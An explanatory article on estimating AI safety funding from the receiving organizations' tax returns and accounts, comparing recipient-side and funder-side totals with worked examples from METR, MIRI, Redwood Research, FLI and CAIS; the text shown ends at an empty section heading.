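# Estimating AI safety funding from the tax filings and accounts of the organizations that receive it

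## What it means to count funding from the receiving end

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies and governments do some of this work, but nonprofits funded by gifts and grants do much of it. The field's total funding has to be estimated, and there are two ways to do so. A funder-side estimate adds up the grants that foundations and other donors announce or list, while a recipient-side estimate adds up the income or spending that the receiving organizations report.

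In the United States, recipient-side estimates are based mainly on Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public can read all of it except certain information about contributors, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). British charities and companies file accounts with public registers.

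The two kinds of estimate differ in whom they cover. They also differ in when they count the money, because grants generally take more than a year to go from donor to recipient to researcher's salary.

### The stages of a grant

Suppose that in November 2023 a foundation signs an agreement to give a small US research institute $3 million, which commits it to three yearly payments of $1 million. The payments reach the institute in January of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The foundation announces the grant on its website in February 2024, three months after signing. Such delays are common. *Our process for publishing grant pages*, from Open Philanthropy (the field's largest funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving), mentions both a backlog of pages and grantees who ask for time to prepare a press release or a website.

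The institute's accountant records the whole grant as revenue in 2023, because accrual accounting counts income when the organization gains a right to it rather than when the cash arrives. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026) give a similar example, in which the organization reports a grant payable in future years at its present value, slightly less than its face amount. Under cash accounting, the institute would report $1 million in each of the three years after 2023.

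The institute then has to hire people, which takes time. If it spends $0.6 million in 2024, $1.1 million in 2025 and $1.3 million in 2026, outsiders learn of this even later. According to Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, the IRS received the 2022 and 2023 returns of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a real AI safety nonprofit, each on 15 November of the following year. On that timetable, the invented grant would first appear in a return in November 2024, and the last of the spending would appear in November 2027, four years after the signing.

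| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's list, by date of award | $3.0M | – | – | – |
| Funder's list, by date of announcement | – | $3.0M | – | – |
| Funder's payments | – | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Recipient's revenue, accrual basis | $3.0M | – | – | – |
| Recipient's revenue, cash basis | – | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Recipient's expenses | – | $0.6M | $1.1M | $1.3M |

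A total for 2024 could therefore include $3 million, $1 million, $600,000 or nothing from the same grant, without anyone having made a mistake. Accrual revenue is just as uneven from year to year as the funder's list, so using the recipient's accounts smooths out a multi-year grant only if one counts spending instead of income.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is an early recipient-side estimate. Its author tried to count money when the work was done, not when a funder announced a grant or set money aside. One set of grants came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and funds other groups. FLI awarded them in 2015, and the author assumed that grantees spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later, partly because money takes months to get through a university's administration. The same schedule would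 put $1.11 million of the invented grant in 2024, $0.93 million in 2025 and $0.96 million after that. The schedule is close enough for a field total but, as the author conceded, wrong for individual grants.

### The terms of the accounts

The tax return for the 2024 fiscal year of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a figure for each of the basic terms. The numbers are in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in the news organization's free database of nonprofit returns.

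Revenue is everything that came in during the year, which for METR was $13.64 million. Contributions are the gifts and grants within revenue. They came to $13.60 million, and about $36,000 of investment income made up the rest. Expenses are the cost of what the organization did in the year, including any grants it made to others, and came to $8.23 million. Net assets are what the organization owns minus what it owes at the end of the fiscal year. METR owned $6.54 million and owed $1.14 million, which left $5.40 million. This equals its revenue minus its expenses to the dollar, which implies that METR began the year with no net assets.

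Net assets can include money an organization has not yet received, so they are easy to misread as cash. At the end of 2024 the invented institute would have net assets of $2.4 million, made up of $0.4 million in cash and $2 million that the foundation still owes it.

Regranting means passing received money on to another organization, which reports it again. METR began as a team inside ARC, and Siviq, another database of returns, lists a payment of about $4.5 million from ARC to METR with the purpose "Program Spin-off". ARC's 2024 expenses of $9.05 million include this payment. Adding ARC's and METR's expenses as reported gives $17.3 million, which counts the transferred money twice. Without the transfer, the total is $12.8 million. Income has the same problem, since donors' money for the team was presumably counted in ARC's revenue when they gave it and again in METR's contributions when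 ARC passed it on.

### Why anyone would check the funders' totals

The standard funder-side estimate comes from Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (updated January 2025). McAleese used the public grant databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, which mostly distributes investor Jaan Tallinn's money), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF, which makes small grants) and other sources. He added up the grants aimed at risks from advanced AI for each year and got $111.2 million for 2024. He excluded Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF to avoid double counting. He also warned that Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate because it often makes large multi-year grants. For example, $11 million for five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, is counted entirely in 2021.

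A method like this can only find donors who publish their gifts or whose gifts someone else makes public. McAleese's chart omits smaller funds and many individual donors, so he thought the result was probably too low. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. No foundation's database would contain that gift, and McAleese had to put it under "Other". Public records are incomplete even for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from mid-2026, puts its AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million, but that figure includes only public grants, and the bulletin's author did not know the total of the non-public ones.

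A recipient reports gifts from all donors together on the contributions line of its tax return. The donors' names are usually withheld from the public copy. A total based on recipients' returns can therefore show that a total based on funders' records is too low, without showing who gave the rest.

The other reason for checking is that funders' lists record awards. Several of the bulletin's figures for 2025 are further from actual payments than a reader of its table might guess:

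- The $35 million for SFF comes from a list of recommendations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the same 89 recommended organizations and sorted them by looking at their websites.
- The $10 million for Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, is the announced size of a program.
- The $10 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund appears to be a third of the $30 million it had raised over three years, because the fund had not reported what it paid out.

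Awards may also go unpaid or have to be returned. The FTX Future Fund began making grants in early 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese counted about $32 million of its AI safety grants, stopping at August because recipients had to return many of the later ones. He added that even this total could be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier awards. Counting recipients' expenses avoids this problem because recipients can't spend a grant they never receive.

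### What recipients' records miss

The largest omission is the safety teams inside AI companies. These teams do not file separate returns, so McAleese estimated the cost of four of them (at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture) from guessed team sizes and salaries. He doubled the salaries to cover overheads, a rule of thumb based on nonprofits' tax returns, in which total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It dates from when LinkedIn showed 164 employees at Anthropic, so it is of little use for estimating current spending.

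Government institutes are also missing from these filings and accounts. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce, an amount comparable to McAleese's total for 2024, but this money will not appear in any charity's accounts. The IRS does not require US governmental units to file Form 990.

Small recipients file less financial information, and some file none. A US organization with gross receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file a shorter form, and one that normally takes in $50,000 or less need only send an electronic notice, which ProPublica leaves out of its database. Individual researchers file no organizational return. These gaps matter for counting LTFF's grants, because its median AI safety grant is $25,000 and many of its grants go to individuals. For such grants, the funder's list is a better record than the recipient's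 filings, and it is often the only record available.

Each method counts money that the other misses, so either total could be the larger one. Similar totals are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the money from unlisted donors, which only the recipient-side estimate includes, may happen to be about equal to the grants to individuals, which only the funder-side estimate includes.

### Money in and money spent

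Recipients' records show both how much money the organizations received and how much they spent, on different lines of the accounts. For most small nonprofits, the two amounts are fairly close over a few years. The gap is most extreme at FLI, as the figures in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show.

| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
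| 2021 | $670.5M | $549.5M | $16.1M | $537.1M |
| 2022 | $0.02M | −$85.6M | $379.0M | $11.6M |
| 2023 | $4.9M | $4.7M | $16.3M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $21.1M | $21.3M | $17.4M | $5.1M |

In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave FLI a very large donation in cryptocurrency, which McAleese left out of his chart. FLI then lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. These losses are subtracted from revenue, which was negative in 2022. Contributions are therefore the right line to use for money coming in, although the $670.5 million in contributions overstates what FLI ever had available to spend.

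Expenses need an adjustment too, because they include grants to other organizations. According to the Future of Life Institute's statements for 2022 and 2023, $372.7 million of its $379.0 million in expenses for 2022 was grants to other charitable organizations. FLI's total expenses fell by 96% between 2022 and 2023, but its spending on its own activities rose slightly, from about $6.3 million to $6.5 million. For 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* puts grants at 49% of roughly $17 million, which leaves a little under $9 million for its own activities. To measure work, one has to subtract grants to others and count that money where the recipients spend it.

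FLI's income for 2024 is harder to interpret. Its tax return shows $21.1 million in contributions, but FLI itself reports only $85,000 in income from individual and new donors and attributes the rest of its spending to its endowment. Yet it began the year with only $1.2 million in net assets, far too little to cover $17 million of spending. Most likely, another organization holds the endowment and passes money back to FLI, which records it as a contribution, though neither source states this. If so, adding FLI's contributions for 2021 and 2024 counts part of Buterin's gift twice, even though the total includes only one organization.

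## Budgets and headcounts that organizations report themselves

Besides filing tax returns, nonprofits give financial figures in fundraising posts, audited statements and replies to people who ask. These figures can cover university groups and small projects that file no return of their own. Outsiders rarely check any of them except those in audited statements.

### The 2017 study

Sebastian Farquhar based *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* on organizations' budgets. He included groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) from superintelligent machines. Some described themselves that way, and people in the field pointed him to others. If only part of an organization's work qualified, he counted that share of its budget, based on how its projects were divided. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science that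 might turn out to be useful for safety.

| Year | Total | Main source of spending or growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M | Nearly all at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford |
| 2015 | $3.28M | Growth at MIRI, first researchers at companies |
| 2016 | $6.56M | FLI's grantees, more hiring by companies |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5M | New university centers |

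The doubling in 2016 comes partly from his schedule for FLI's grantees, in which spending begins that year. A list of grants by award date would show the jump a year earlier.

Companies published no safety budgets, so Farquhar asked researchers how much time they and their colleagues spent on safety and multiplied the answer by $300,000 per person, including overheads and computing. He thought Google DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) by the end of 2016, whose work would cost $0.9 million to $1.2 million a year at that rate. MIRI's whole budget was $1.75 million, and it had seven research fellows. Several researchers had just moved from nonprofits to companies, and Farquhar noted that such a move could multiply a person's cost in his model by about ten, so some of the growth in his totals comes from higher pay for the same people.

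He was also unsure that he had avoided double counting. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded one research center, SAIRC, through FLI, and he listed it only under FHI. He thought the field had enough regranting that he might have missed other cases. He could just as easily have undercounted by overlooking whole organizations. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training group, had not published an estimate for 2017, and he thought it might account for more than 10% of the field. His forecast also left out FLI's next round of grants and a center that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning.

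Farquhar called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess, mainly because he did not know how fast the new centers could hire. Tax returns are little help in checking it because university centers and company teams do not file their own. MIRI's part is easier to check. In 2016 MIRI told donors it would spend $2 million to $2.2 million the next year, and its plan was about right, since it spent just under $2.1 million according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

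MIRI's income was much harder to predict. It raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than 2.5 times as much as in 2016, largely because of a boom in cryptocurrency. That was about $3.75 million more than it spent, a gap equal to more than a third of Farquhar's forecast for the entire field. If he had been forecasting income, MIRI alone would have made his total badly wrong.

### Fundraising posts and audited statements

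A post like MIRI's can name donors, whose names are usually missing from the public copy of a tax return. MIRI listed $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $200,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, which together made up a quarter of the year's total. Cryptocurrency gifts made up about 42%, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin. The names help show which gifts already appear in the funders' lists and which, like most of the cryptocurrency, do not.

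No outsider checks an organization's post about its own finances before it appears. In its post about 2017, MIRI warned that the amounts might differ slightly from its audited accounts because it tracked donations differently for its own purposes. MIRI published the post in November 2018, which was not especially quick, since one would expect a tax return for 2017 at about the same time.

An independent accounting firm audited MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024. It tested a sample of the evidence behind the figures and concluded that the statements were fair "in all material respects", meaning that it found no error large enough to change a reasonable reader's judgment. The audit is strong evidence for total expenses but weaker evidence for how they divide between research, outreach and administration, because management splits salaries using its own estimates of staff time. Auditors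 also have no reason to decide how much of an organization's work is AI safety, so Farquhar would have had to guess the shares even with audited accounts for every group on his list.

Audited statements also show when an organization uses up gifts that donors restricted to a particular purpose or period. In 2024, MIRI received about $310,000 in new restricted money, and $3.07 million of older restricted money became available for its work. The older money, which had already been recorded as income, equaled 47% of MIRI's expenses for the year. A Form 990 gives the restricted balance at the start and end of the year but doesn't separate new gifts from the use of old ones. The notes to the statements also explain the accounting rules. MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its value on the day of the gift, less any later impairment, so if the price has risen, the holding is worth more than the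 accounts show.

### Larks's yearly comparisons

Larks, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed AI safety organizations every year for six years. He wanted to help donors compare each group's research with its budget, so he collected figures on spending and reserves from public sources and from the organizations themselves. These are some of the figures in his review for 2021:

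| Organization | Spent in 2020 | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.5M | about $7.5M | $6M | $30M |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $1.65M | $1.25M | $1.75M | $11M |
| Ought (a research nonprofit) | $1.2M | $1.4M | $2.0M | $3.8M |
| AI Impacts (a forecasting group) | $0.28M | $0.24M | $0.65M | $0.34M |
| AI Safety Camp (a training program) | $0.01M | $0.03M | $0.15M | $0.24M |

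Some of these organizations are hard or impossible to find in tax returns. CHAI is part of the University of California, Berkeley, which does not file a separate return for it. MIRI managed AI Impacts' money, so AI Impacts' spending may already be in MIRI's accounts, and adding the two rows could count it twice.

CHAI's row also shows how much a multi-year grant can distort the estimate for a single year. CHAI spent $1.25 million in 2021, but McAleese counted its whole $11 million grant from Open Philanthropy in that year. Presumably, most of the $11 million that CHAI held in cash and pledges came from the same grant.

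Larks divided reserves by planned spending to see how long each group could last without new money. This gave CHAI about six years and AI Impacts about six months. He described the calculation as very naive, and the plans it used were often too high. CHAI had spent well below its plan for 2021 because of the pandemic. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group, had planned to spend £1.4 million in the 2020–21 academic year and spent £1 million. Last year's actual spending is a better figure for a field total than next year's budget.

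Larks sent organizations drafts of their own sections so they could correct mistakes, but he did not audit their answers. He reported that MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $6 million in 2022. MIRI's audited net assets at the start of 2023 were $23.8 million, which closely matches his figures if MIRI raised little in 2022. FHI gave him no figures, apparently because Oxford had banned it from fundraising.

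Larks stopped writing the reviews because they took too long and he had many conflicts of interest. He also thought small donors needed them less now that large funders supported the field. Later guides don't quite replace his tables. The *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* estimates funding and staff for different lines of research, but its categories overlap substantially, so adding them up risks double counting. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, by the blogger Zvi (2025), lets readers sort organizations by how much funding they need, which is useful to donors but doesn't measure how much the organizations spent.

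### Multiplying staff by cost per person

An organization that publishes no budget may still list its staff on its website. One can estimate its spending by multiplying the number of staff by an average cost per person, as Farquhar did for company researchers.

In September 2025, McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. He found organizations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

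The count has errors in both directions. Apart Research, a research nonprofit, is on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and the total includes both entries. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university group, 25 non-technical FTEs, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader objected that many university researchers work on AI safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organization. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organizations, not everyone in the field.

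The cost per person is harder to estimate. One way is to multiply a salary by the ratio of total expenses to wages, but in McAleese's two examples, Redwood Research's ratio (3.3) is about twice MIRI's (1.6). MIRI's ratio, calculated from its audited statements, was 1.7 in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024.

Most of that drop came from MIRI's spending on contractors, which fell from $1.39 million in 2023 to $0.74 million in 2024, while salaries rose slightly. The ratio therefore depends partly on whether a group hires people as employees or as contractors. If the headcount already includes contractors, multiplying by this ratio counts their pay twice. MIRI's expenses also include small grants to others, which are not a cost of its own staff.

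For example, at a salary of $150,000, which is McAleese's figure for Conjecture and the lowest of the four company salaries he used, MIRI's ratio gives a cost of $240,000 per person and Redwood's gives $495,000. McAleese's lists contain 1,109 FTEs at organizations that were still active. Of these, 110 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 73 at smaller companies such as Conjecture and Goodfire. Removing them leaves 926, including 136 at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which don't depend on philanthropy.

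| Staff included | FTEs | At $240,000 each | At $495,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the lists | 1,109 | $266M | $549M |
| Without companies | 926 | $222M | $458M |
| Without companies or government | 790 | $190M | $391M |

The choice of ratio alone doubles the result. If the salary could also be anywhere from $100,000 to $200,000, the bottom row ranges from $126 million to $521 million. One can conclude little more from that range than that spending was in the hundreds of millions.

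The next table tests the method on organizations whose expenses are known. It applies the same two costs to McAleese's staff numbers and compares the results with spending in 2024. For MIRI it uses 15 people, because he listed ten researchers until 2024 and five people in advocacy from 2024. The spending figure for FLI leaves out grants to other organizations.

| Organization | FTEs | Headcount estimate | Reported spending, 2024 |
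|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | $7.4M–$15.3M | $8.2M |
| MIRI | 15 | $3.6M–$7.4M | $6.5M |
| FLI | 10 | $2.4M–$5.0M | just under $9M |

METR and MIRI fall within the range, although METR's staff number is from 2025 and may be higher than it was in 2024. But MIRI's salaries came to $4.3 million, or $287,000 for each of the 15 people counted, so either MIRI pays nearly twice the assumed salary or McAleese missed some of its staff. FLI's spending is almost double the top of its range. It may have more staff than he counted, or it may buy much of its campaigning from outside firms, whose work a headcount would miss.

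The method may overestimate spending by university groups, even at the lower cost per person. CHAI's $1.25 million for 2021, divided by the ten people McAleese listed there in 2025, is $125,000 per person. The two figures are from different years, but graduate students cost much less than research staff at a nonprofit. About 125 of the 790 people in the bottom row of the field estimate work in technical research groups at universities. If they cost $125,000 each, the low estimate falls from $190 million to about $175 million.

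## What a US Form 990 shows about income and spending

Estimates of the field's spending made by multiplying headcounts by costs are uncertain by hundreds of millions of dollars. Form 990 gives actual income and spending for each organization that files it, separating gifts from other income and grants from other spending. An estimator still has to choose the right line, because a return contains several numbers that could be mistaken for the organization's funding.

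### Who files which form

An organization may file a shorter form only if its revenue and assets are both under the limits. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how people can manage AI systems that might act against human interests, filed the full form for 2024 because of its assets. It took in only $22,060 that year, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, but owned $6.56 million.

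The short form, Form 990-EZ, has less detail but still includes contributions, grants paid, total expenses and net assets. Form 990-N, the electronic notice for the smallest groups, has no figures for income or spending. A hundred such groups, each with an income of $50,000 or less, would add at most about $5 million a year to an income-based total.

### The parts of the full form

Most of what an estimator needs is in five parts of the form. Siviq reproduces the fields of Redwood's 2024 return, which contain these figures:

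| Part | Contents | Redwood, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| VIII | Revenue, with contributions shown separately | $22,060, including $9,659 in contributions |
| IX | Expenses by type and purpose | $2,922,498, including $679,955 in grants to others |
| X | Balance sheet at the start and end of the year | Net assets of $8,298,895, then $6,497,522 |
| XI | Reconciliation of net assets | A deficit of $2,900,438 and other changes of +$1,099,065 |
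| XII | Accounting method and whether an accountant audited the books | Accrual, no audit |

Redwood's other $12,401 of revenue was miscellaneous income. In other years it earned fees, including $343,734 from its programs in 2023. This income, like FLI's investment losses, is a reason to count contributions instead of revenue.

The IRS withholds the names and amounts on Schedule B, the list of large donors, but Schedule A gives some indirect information about these donors. Schedule A tests whether an organization has broad enough support to count as a public charity. It lists contributions for up to five years, so one return can supply figures for earlier years. It also totals large gifts from donors other than governments and public charities, counting only the part of each donor's giving above 2% of the organization's total support.

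For Redwood, 2% was about $713,000, and the excess was $13.3 million of the $35.3 million in contributions since 2021. At least $13.3 million must have come from large donors such as individuals and private foundations. The rest could have come from public charities, from smaller donors, or from the first $713,000 of each large donor's gifts.

Part IX begins with grants to other organizations. Redwood's 2024 grants totaled $679,955 and all went to Constellation Research Center, a shared office for AI safety work that Redwood had turned into a separate nonprofit. Of that total, $250,000 was cash and the rest was the value of improvements to a leased building, so expenses can include things that no one paid for that year. Subtracting the grants from total expenses leaves $2.24 million for Redwood's own work.

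The other lines in Part IX follow ordinary office accounting and don't correspond well to the costs of AI research. There is no line for computing, for example. Redwood paid three companies about $623,000 for computing power and access to AI models, more than a quarter of its spending on its own work. It presumably spread this money across the lines for office expenses ($570,000), information technology ($270,000) and perhaps others.

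Grants also distort headcount estimates that rely on the ratio of total expenses to wages. Redwood's ratio for 2023 is 3.8 with grants included and 2.3 without them. The high multiplier that McAleese took from Redwood's returns may therefore partly reflect money that Redwood granted to others.

The balance sheet in Part X has a line for pledges and grants receivable, which is the money donors still owe the organization. Redwood reported zero on that line at the end of 2024 and held $6.06 million in cash and savings, enough to pay for more than two years of work at its current rate of spending without a new grant.

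Part XI explains the change in net assets over the year. It starts with the opening balance, adds the year's surplus or subtracts its deficit, then lists changes that the form leaves out of revenue and expenses. The most common are gains and losses on investments that the organization still holds. For example, MIRI had a deficit of $4.97 million in 2024, but its net assets fell by only $4.42 million because its investments rose by $558,102. The yearly figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* imply that its net assets fell by $5.85 million in 2022, which was $2.43 million more than its deficit. The difference was probably due to investment losses, since markets fell that year. Estimating MIRI's spending from the change in its reserves would therefore give the wrong figure for both years.

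### When a multi-year grant becomes revenue

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, distinguishes between unconditional and conditional grants. A grant is conditional if the agreement sets a barrier the recipient must overcome, such as raising matching funds or completing a specified set of experiments, and lets the funder take the money back or stop paying if the recipient fails. A routine requirement to send an annual report doesn't count as a barrier.

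Under accrual accounting, an organization records an unconditional grant as revenue in full at the start, but records a conditional grant in stages as it meets each condition. If the funder pays early, the organization records the cash as a liability until it meets the condition.

The $3 million grant in the example had no conditions, so the institute reported all of it in 2023. Suppose instead that the foundation could cancel each yearly installment if the institute had not finished a particular set of experiments. If the institute finishes one set a year from 2024 to 2026, it reports $1 million in each of those years and nothing in 2023, even though the payments and the research are the same as under the unconditional grant.

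Unlike a condition, a restriction limits how or when the recipient may use the money without putting its right to the money in doubt. The recipient records a restricted grant as revenue immediately and keeps it in a separate class of net assets until it can use it. A grant "for interpretability research in 2027" could be revenue in 2025.

The form doesn't label grants as conditional or unconditional, but a large receivables balance suggests that the organization has already recorded as income money that will arrive later. MIRI had $6.25 million in restricted net assets at the end of 2024 but was owed only $58,359, so it had already received nearly all of that restricted money.

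The same rules apply to grants an organization gives. If it promises another group three years of unconditional support, it records the whole amount as an expense in the first year, so total expenses can jump just as revenue can. Subtracting grants to others from total expenses removes both this jump and the double counting.

### Redwood Research from 2021 to 2024

Redwood's first four returns show how misleading one year of revenue can be.

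| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90M | $2.34M | +$11.56M | $11.56M |
| 2022 | $12.05M | $12.76M | −$0.71M | $10.85M |
| 2023 | $10.04M | $12.59M | −$2.55M | $8.30M |
| 2024 | $0.02M | $2.92M | −$2.90M | $6.50M |
| Total | $36.01M | $30.61M | +$5.40M | – |

Redwood's revenue was almost six times its expenses in 2021 and less than 1% of them in 2024. Over 2021–2024 as a whole, its revenue was only 18% higher than its expenses. A funding estimate based on income would include nearly $14 million for Redwood in the year it started and almost nothing in 2024, when it was still paying research staff from its reserves.

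Redwood's expenses fell after 2023 for two reasons. The first is that it had far fewer employees. Intellispect, another database built from returns, lists 38 employees for 2022, while the 2024 return lists six. The 2023 return lists four technical staff whose jobs ended between June and November of that year.

The second cause is the separation of Constellation. Redwood's early work also included a shared office and a one-month training course, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group*. In 2023 Redwood reported $5.10 million in grants to others, which left $7.49 million for its own work. Spending on its own work fell by 70% the next year, while its total expenses fell by 77%.

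Most of the 2023 grants were a transfer to the new organization. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* lists $4.34 million from Redwood that a donor had given Redwood for Constellation's use. The money therefore counted as income twice, first for Redwood and then for Constellation. The double-counted amount may be larger, because the transfer also included unspecified other assets. Constellation received $4,895,655 in contributions that year, exactly $202,000 less than Redwood's grants to others. Such a round difference suggests that all of Constellation's contributions came from Redwood and that Redwood gave the remaining $202,000 elsewhere.

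Redwood's surpluses and deficits add up to $5.40 million, but it had net assets of $6.50 million at the end of 2024. The figures match exactly until the end of 2023, so the whole difference of $1,099,065 arose in the 2024 return. Redwood reported it in Part XI under "other changes". In Schedule O, where organizations explain their entries, Redwood described it only as a "book/tax GAAP adjustment" (GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles). Apparently, Redwood's own books and its tax returns had treated something differently, and this entry reconciled them.

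Neither the form nor the note identifies the transaction, but the balance sheet points to a possible explanation. Redwood's cash and savings rose by about $432,000 in 2024, although it had almost no revenue and a deficit of $2.90 million. Its "other assets" fell by $5.54 million and its "other liabilities" by $3.67 million. The remaining $426,334 in other assets is labeled "due to/from Constellation". The two organizations were most likely settling accounts after their separation, and the adjustment may be part of that.

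If the adjustment corrects earlier years, Redwood understated its four-year revenue, overstated its expenses, or both, by a total of $1.1 million. That is 3% to 4% of either its revenue or its expenses over the four years, and hardly matters for a field total. It matters more for a single year, since it equals almost half of what Redwood spent on its own work in 2024.

### How a $36 million grant could appear

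Redwood's next returns may look very different. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood, which Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant. That is as much as all the revenue Redwood reported from 2021 to 2024. The grant can't already be in those figures, because Redwood's contributions for 2024 were under $10,000 and no donor owed it anything at the end of the year.

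Suppose Redwood signed the agreement in 2026 and the grant covers three years. If the grant is unconditional, the 2026 return will show close to $36 million in contributions, and the next two returns will show nothing more from it. The unpaid part will appear as a receivable and probably raise net assets with donor restrictions, which were zero at the end of 2024. If the grant is conditional and Redwood meets an equal share of the conditions each year, its returns for 2026, 2027 and 2028 will each show $12 million. If Redwood instead signed an unconditional agreement in 2025, the contribution of close to $36 million would appear in the 2025 return.

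Recording the $36 million grant as a single entry would noticeably affect a field total, because it equals about a third of McAleese's total for all AI safety grants in 2024. Redwood's expenses would rise only as it hired people and bought computing. The grant would last 16 years at Redwood's 2024 rate of spending on its own work, and a little under five at its 2023 rate, so Redwood presumably plans to grow, to spread the money over many years, or both.

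### Four organizations in 2024

Revenue and expenses might still match across the field if some organizations saved while others spent their reserves. The returns of METR, MIRI, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit founded in 2022, seem to support this.

| Organization | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.64M | $8.23M | +$5.40M |
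| MIRI | $1.53M | $6.51M | −$4.97M |
| CAIS | $10.2M | $7.2M | +$3.0M |
| Redwood | $0.02M | $2.92M | −$2.90M |
| Total | about $25.4M | about $24.9M | about +$0.5M |

Each organization's revenue differs from its expenses by more than $2 million, but total revenue and total expenses differ by only about 2%. METR's surplus nearly cancels MIRI's deficit, and CAIS's surplus nearly cancels Redwood's deficit. Apart from items such as unrealized investment gains, a group's total revenue minus its total expenses equals the change in its combined net assets, so the two totals match only when those net assets stay about the same.

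With four organizations, the match could easily be luck. If the four gaps kept their sizes but a coin toss decided whether each was a surplus or a deficit, 4 of the 16 possible outcomes would give a combined gap of less than $0.6 million, and the other 12 would give at least $4.4 million. The match would be better evidence if it held for a larger group or for several years.

It doesn't hold for MIRI and Redwood over the previous three years:

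| Year | Combined revenue | Combined expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $39.5M | $9.1M |
| 2022 | $14.0M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $11.9M | $19.5M |
| 2024 | $1.6M | $9.4M |

Both organizations had a large surplus in 2021 and deficits in every year after that, so the gaps between their income and spending added up instead of canceling out. Adding more organizations helps only if their surpluses and deficits are largely independent. A cryptocurrency boom, a large new funder or the collapse of an old one can push many organizations into surplus or deficit at the same time.

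Revenue also tends to exceed expenses at new organizations, because they usually raise money before they can spend it. CAIS had revenue of $6.66 million and expenses of $0.82 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. Redwood and Constellation also had large surpluses in their first years. The AI Futures Project took in $760,281 and spent $226,188 in 2024, according to its return on Siviq. When the field is growing quickly, a total based on income will therefore tend to be higher than one based on spending.

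The table leaves out the AI Futures Project and CAIS's separate policy organization, the CAIS Action Fund, which had revenue of $3.58 million and expenses of $2.39 million in 2024, according to Siviq. Adding both raises total revenue to $29.7 million and total expenses to $27.5 million, and widens the gap between them from $0.5 million to about $2.2 million.

The match between revenue and expenses also depends on money moving between organizations. METR's revenue includes about $4.5 million that it received from ARC when it became independent. Without that transfer, the original four organizations had about $20.9 million in revenue. Redwood and MIRI together gave about $0.8 million to other groups, and subtracting that leaves $24.1 million in expenses, not accounting for any grants CAIS made. These adjustments turn the original surplus of $0.5 million into a deficit of about $3.2 million.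 The adjusted figures are more useful for estimating funding because they avoid most of the double counting.

Returns for 2025 can't yet be used to check whether the 2024 match was a coincidence. In late August 2026, ProPublica had no 2025 return for METR, the largest of the four, and in June Siviq had none for Redwood. Most organizations that take the usual extension have until November to file.

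Adding up more years makes an organization's revenue and expense totals more useful, but it doesn't make them equal. From 2010 to 2024, MIRI reported $65.5 million in revenue and $53.1 million in expenses, so its revenue was 23% higher. Over the last four of those years, the difference was 21%. The gap remains because MIRI still holds much of what donors gave it in 2021. The totals will converge if MIRI spends down its reserves, but an estimator can't assume this will happen within any fixed number of years.

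### How accurate the figures are

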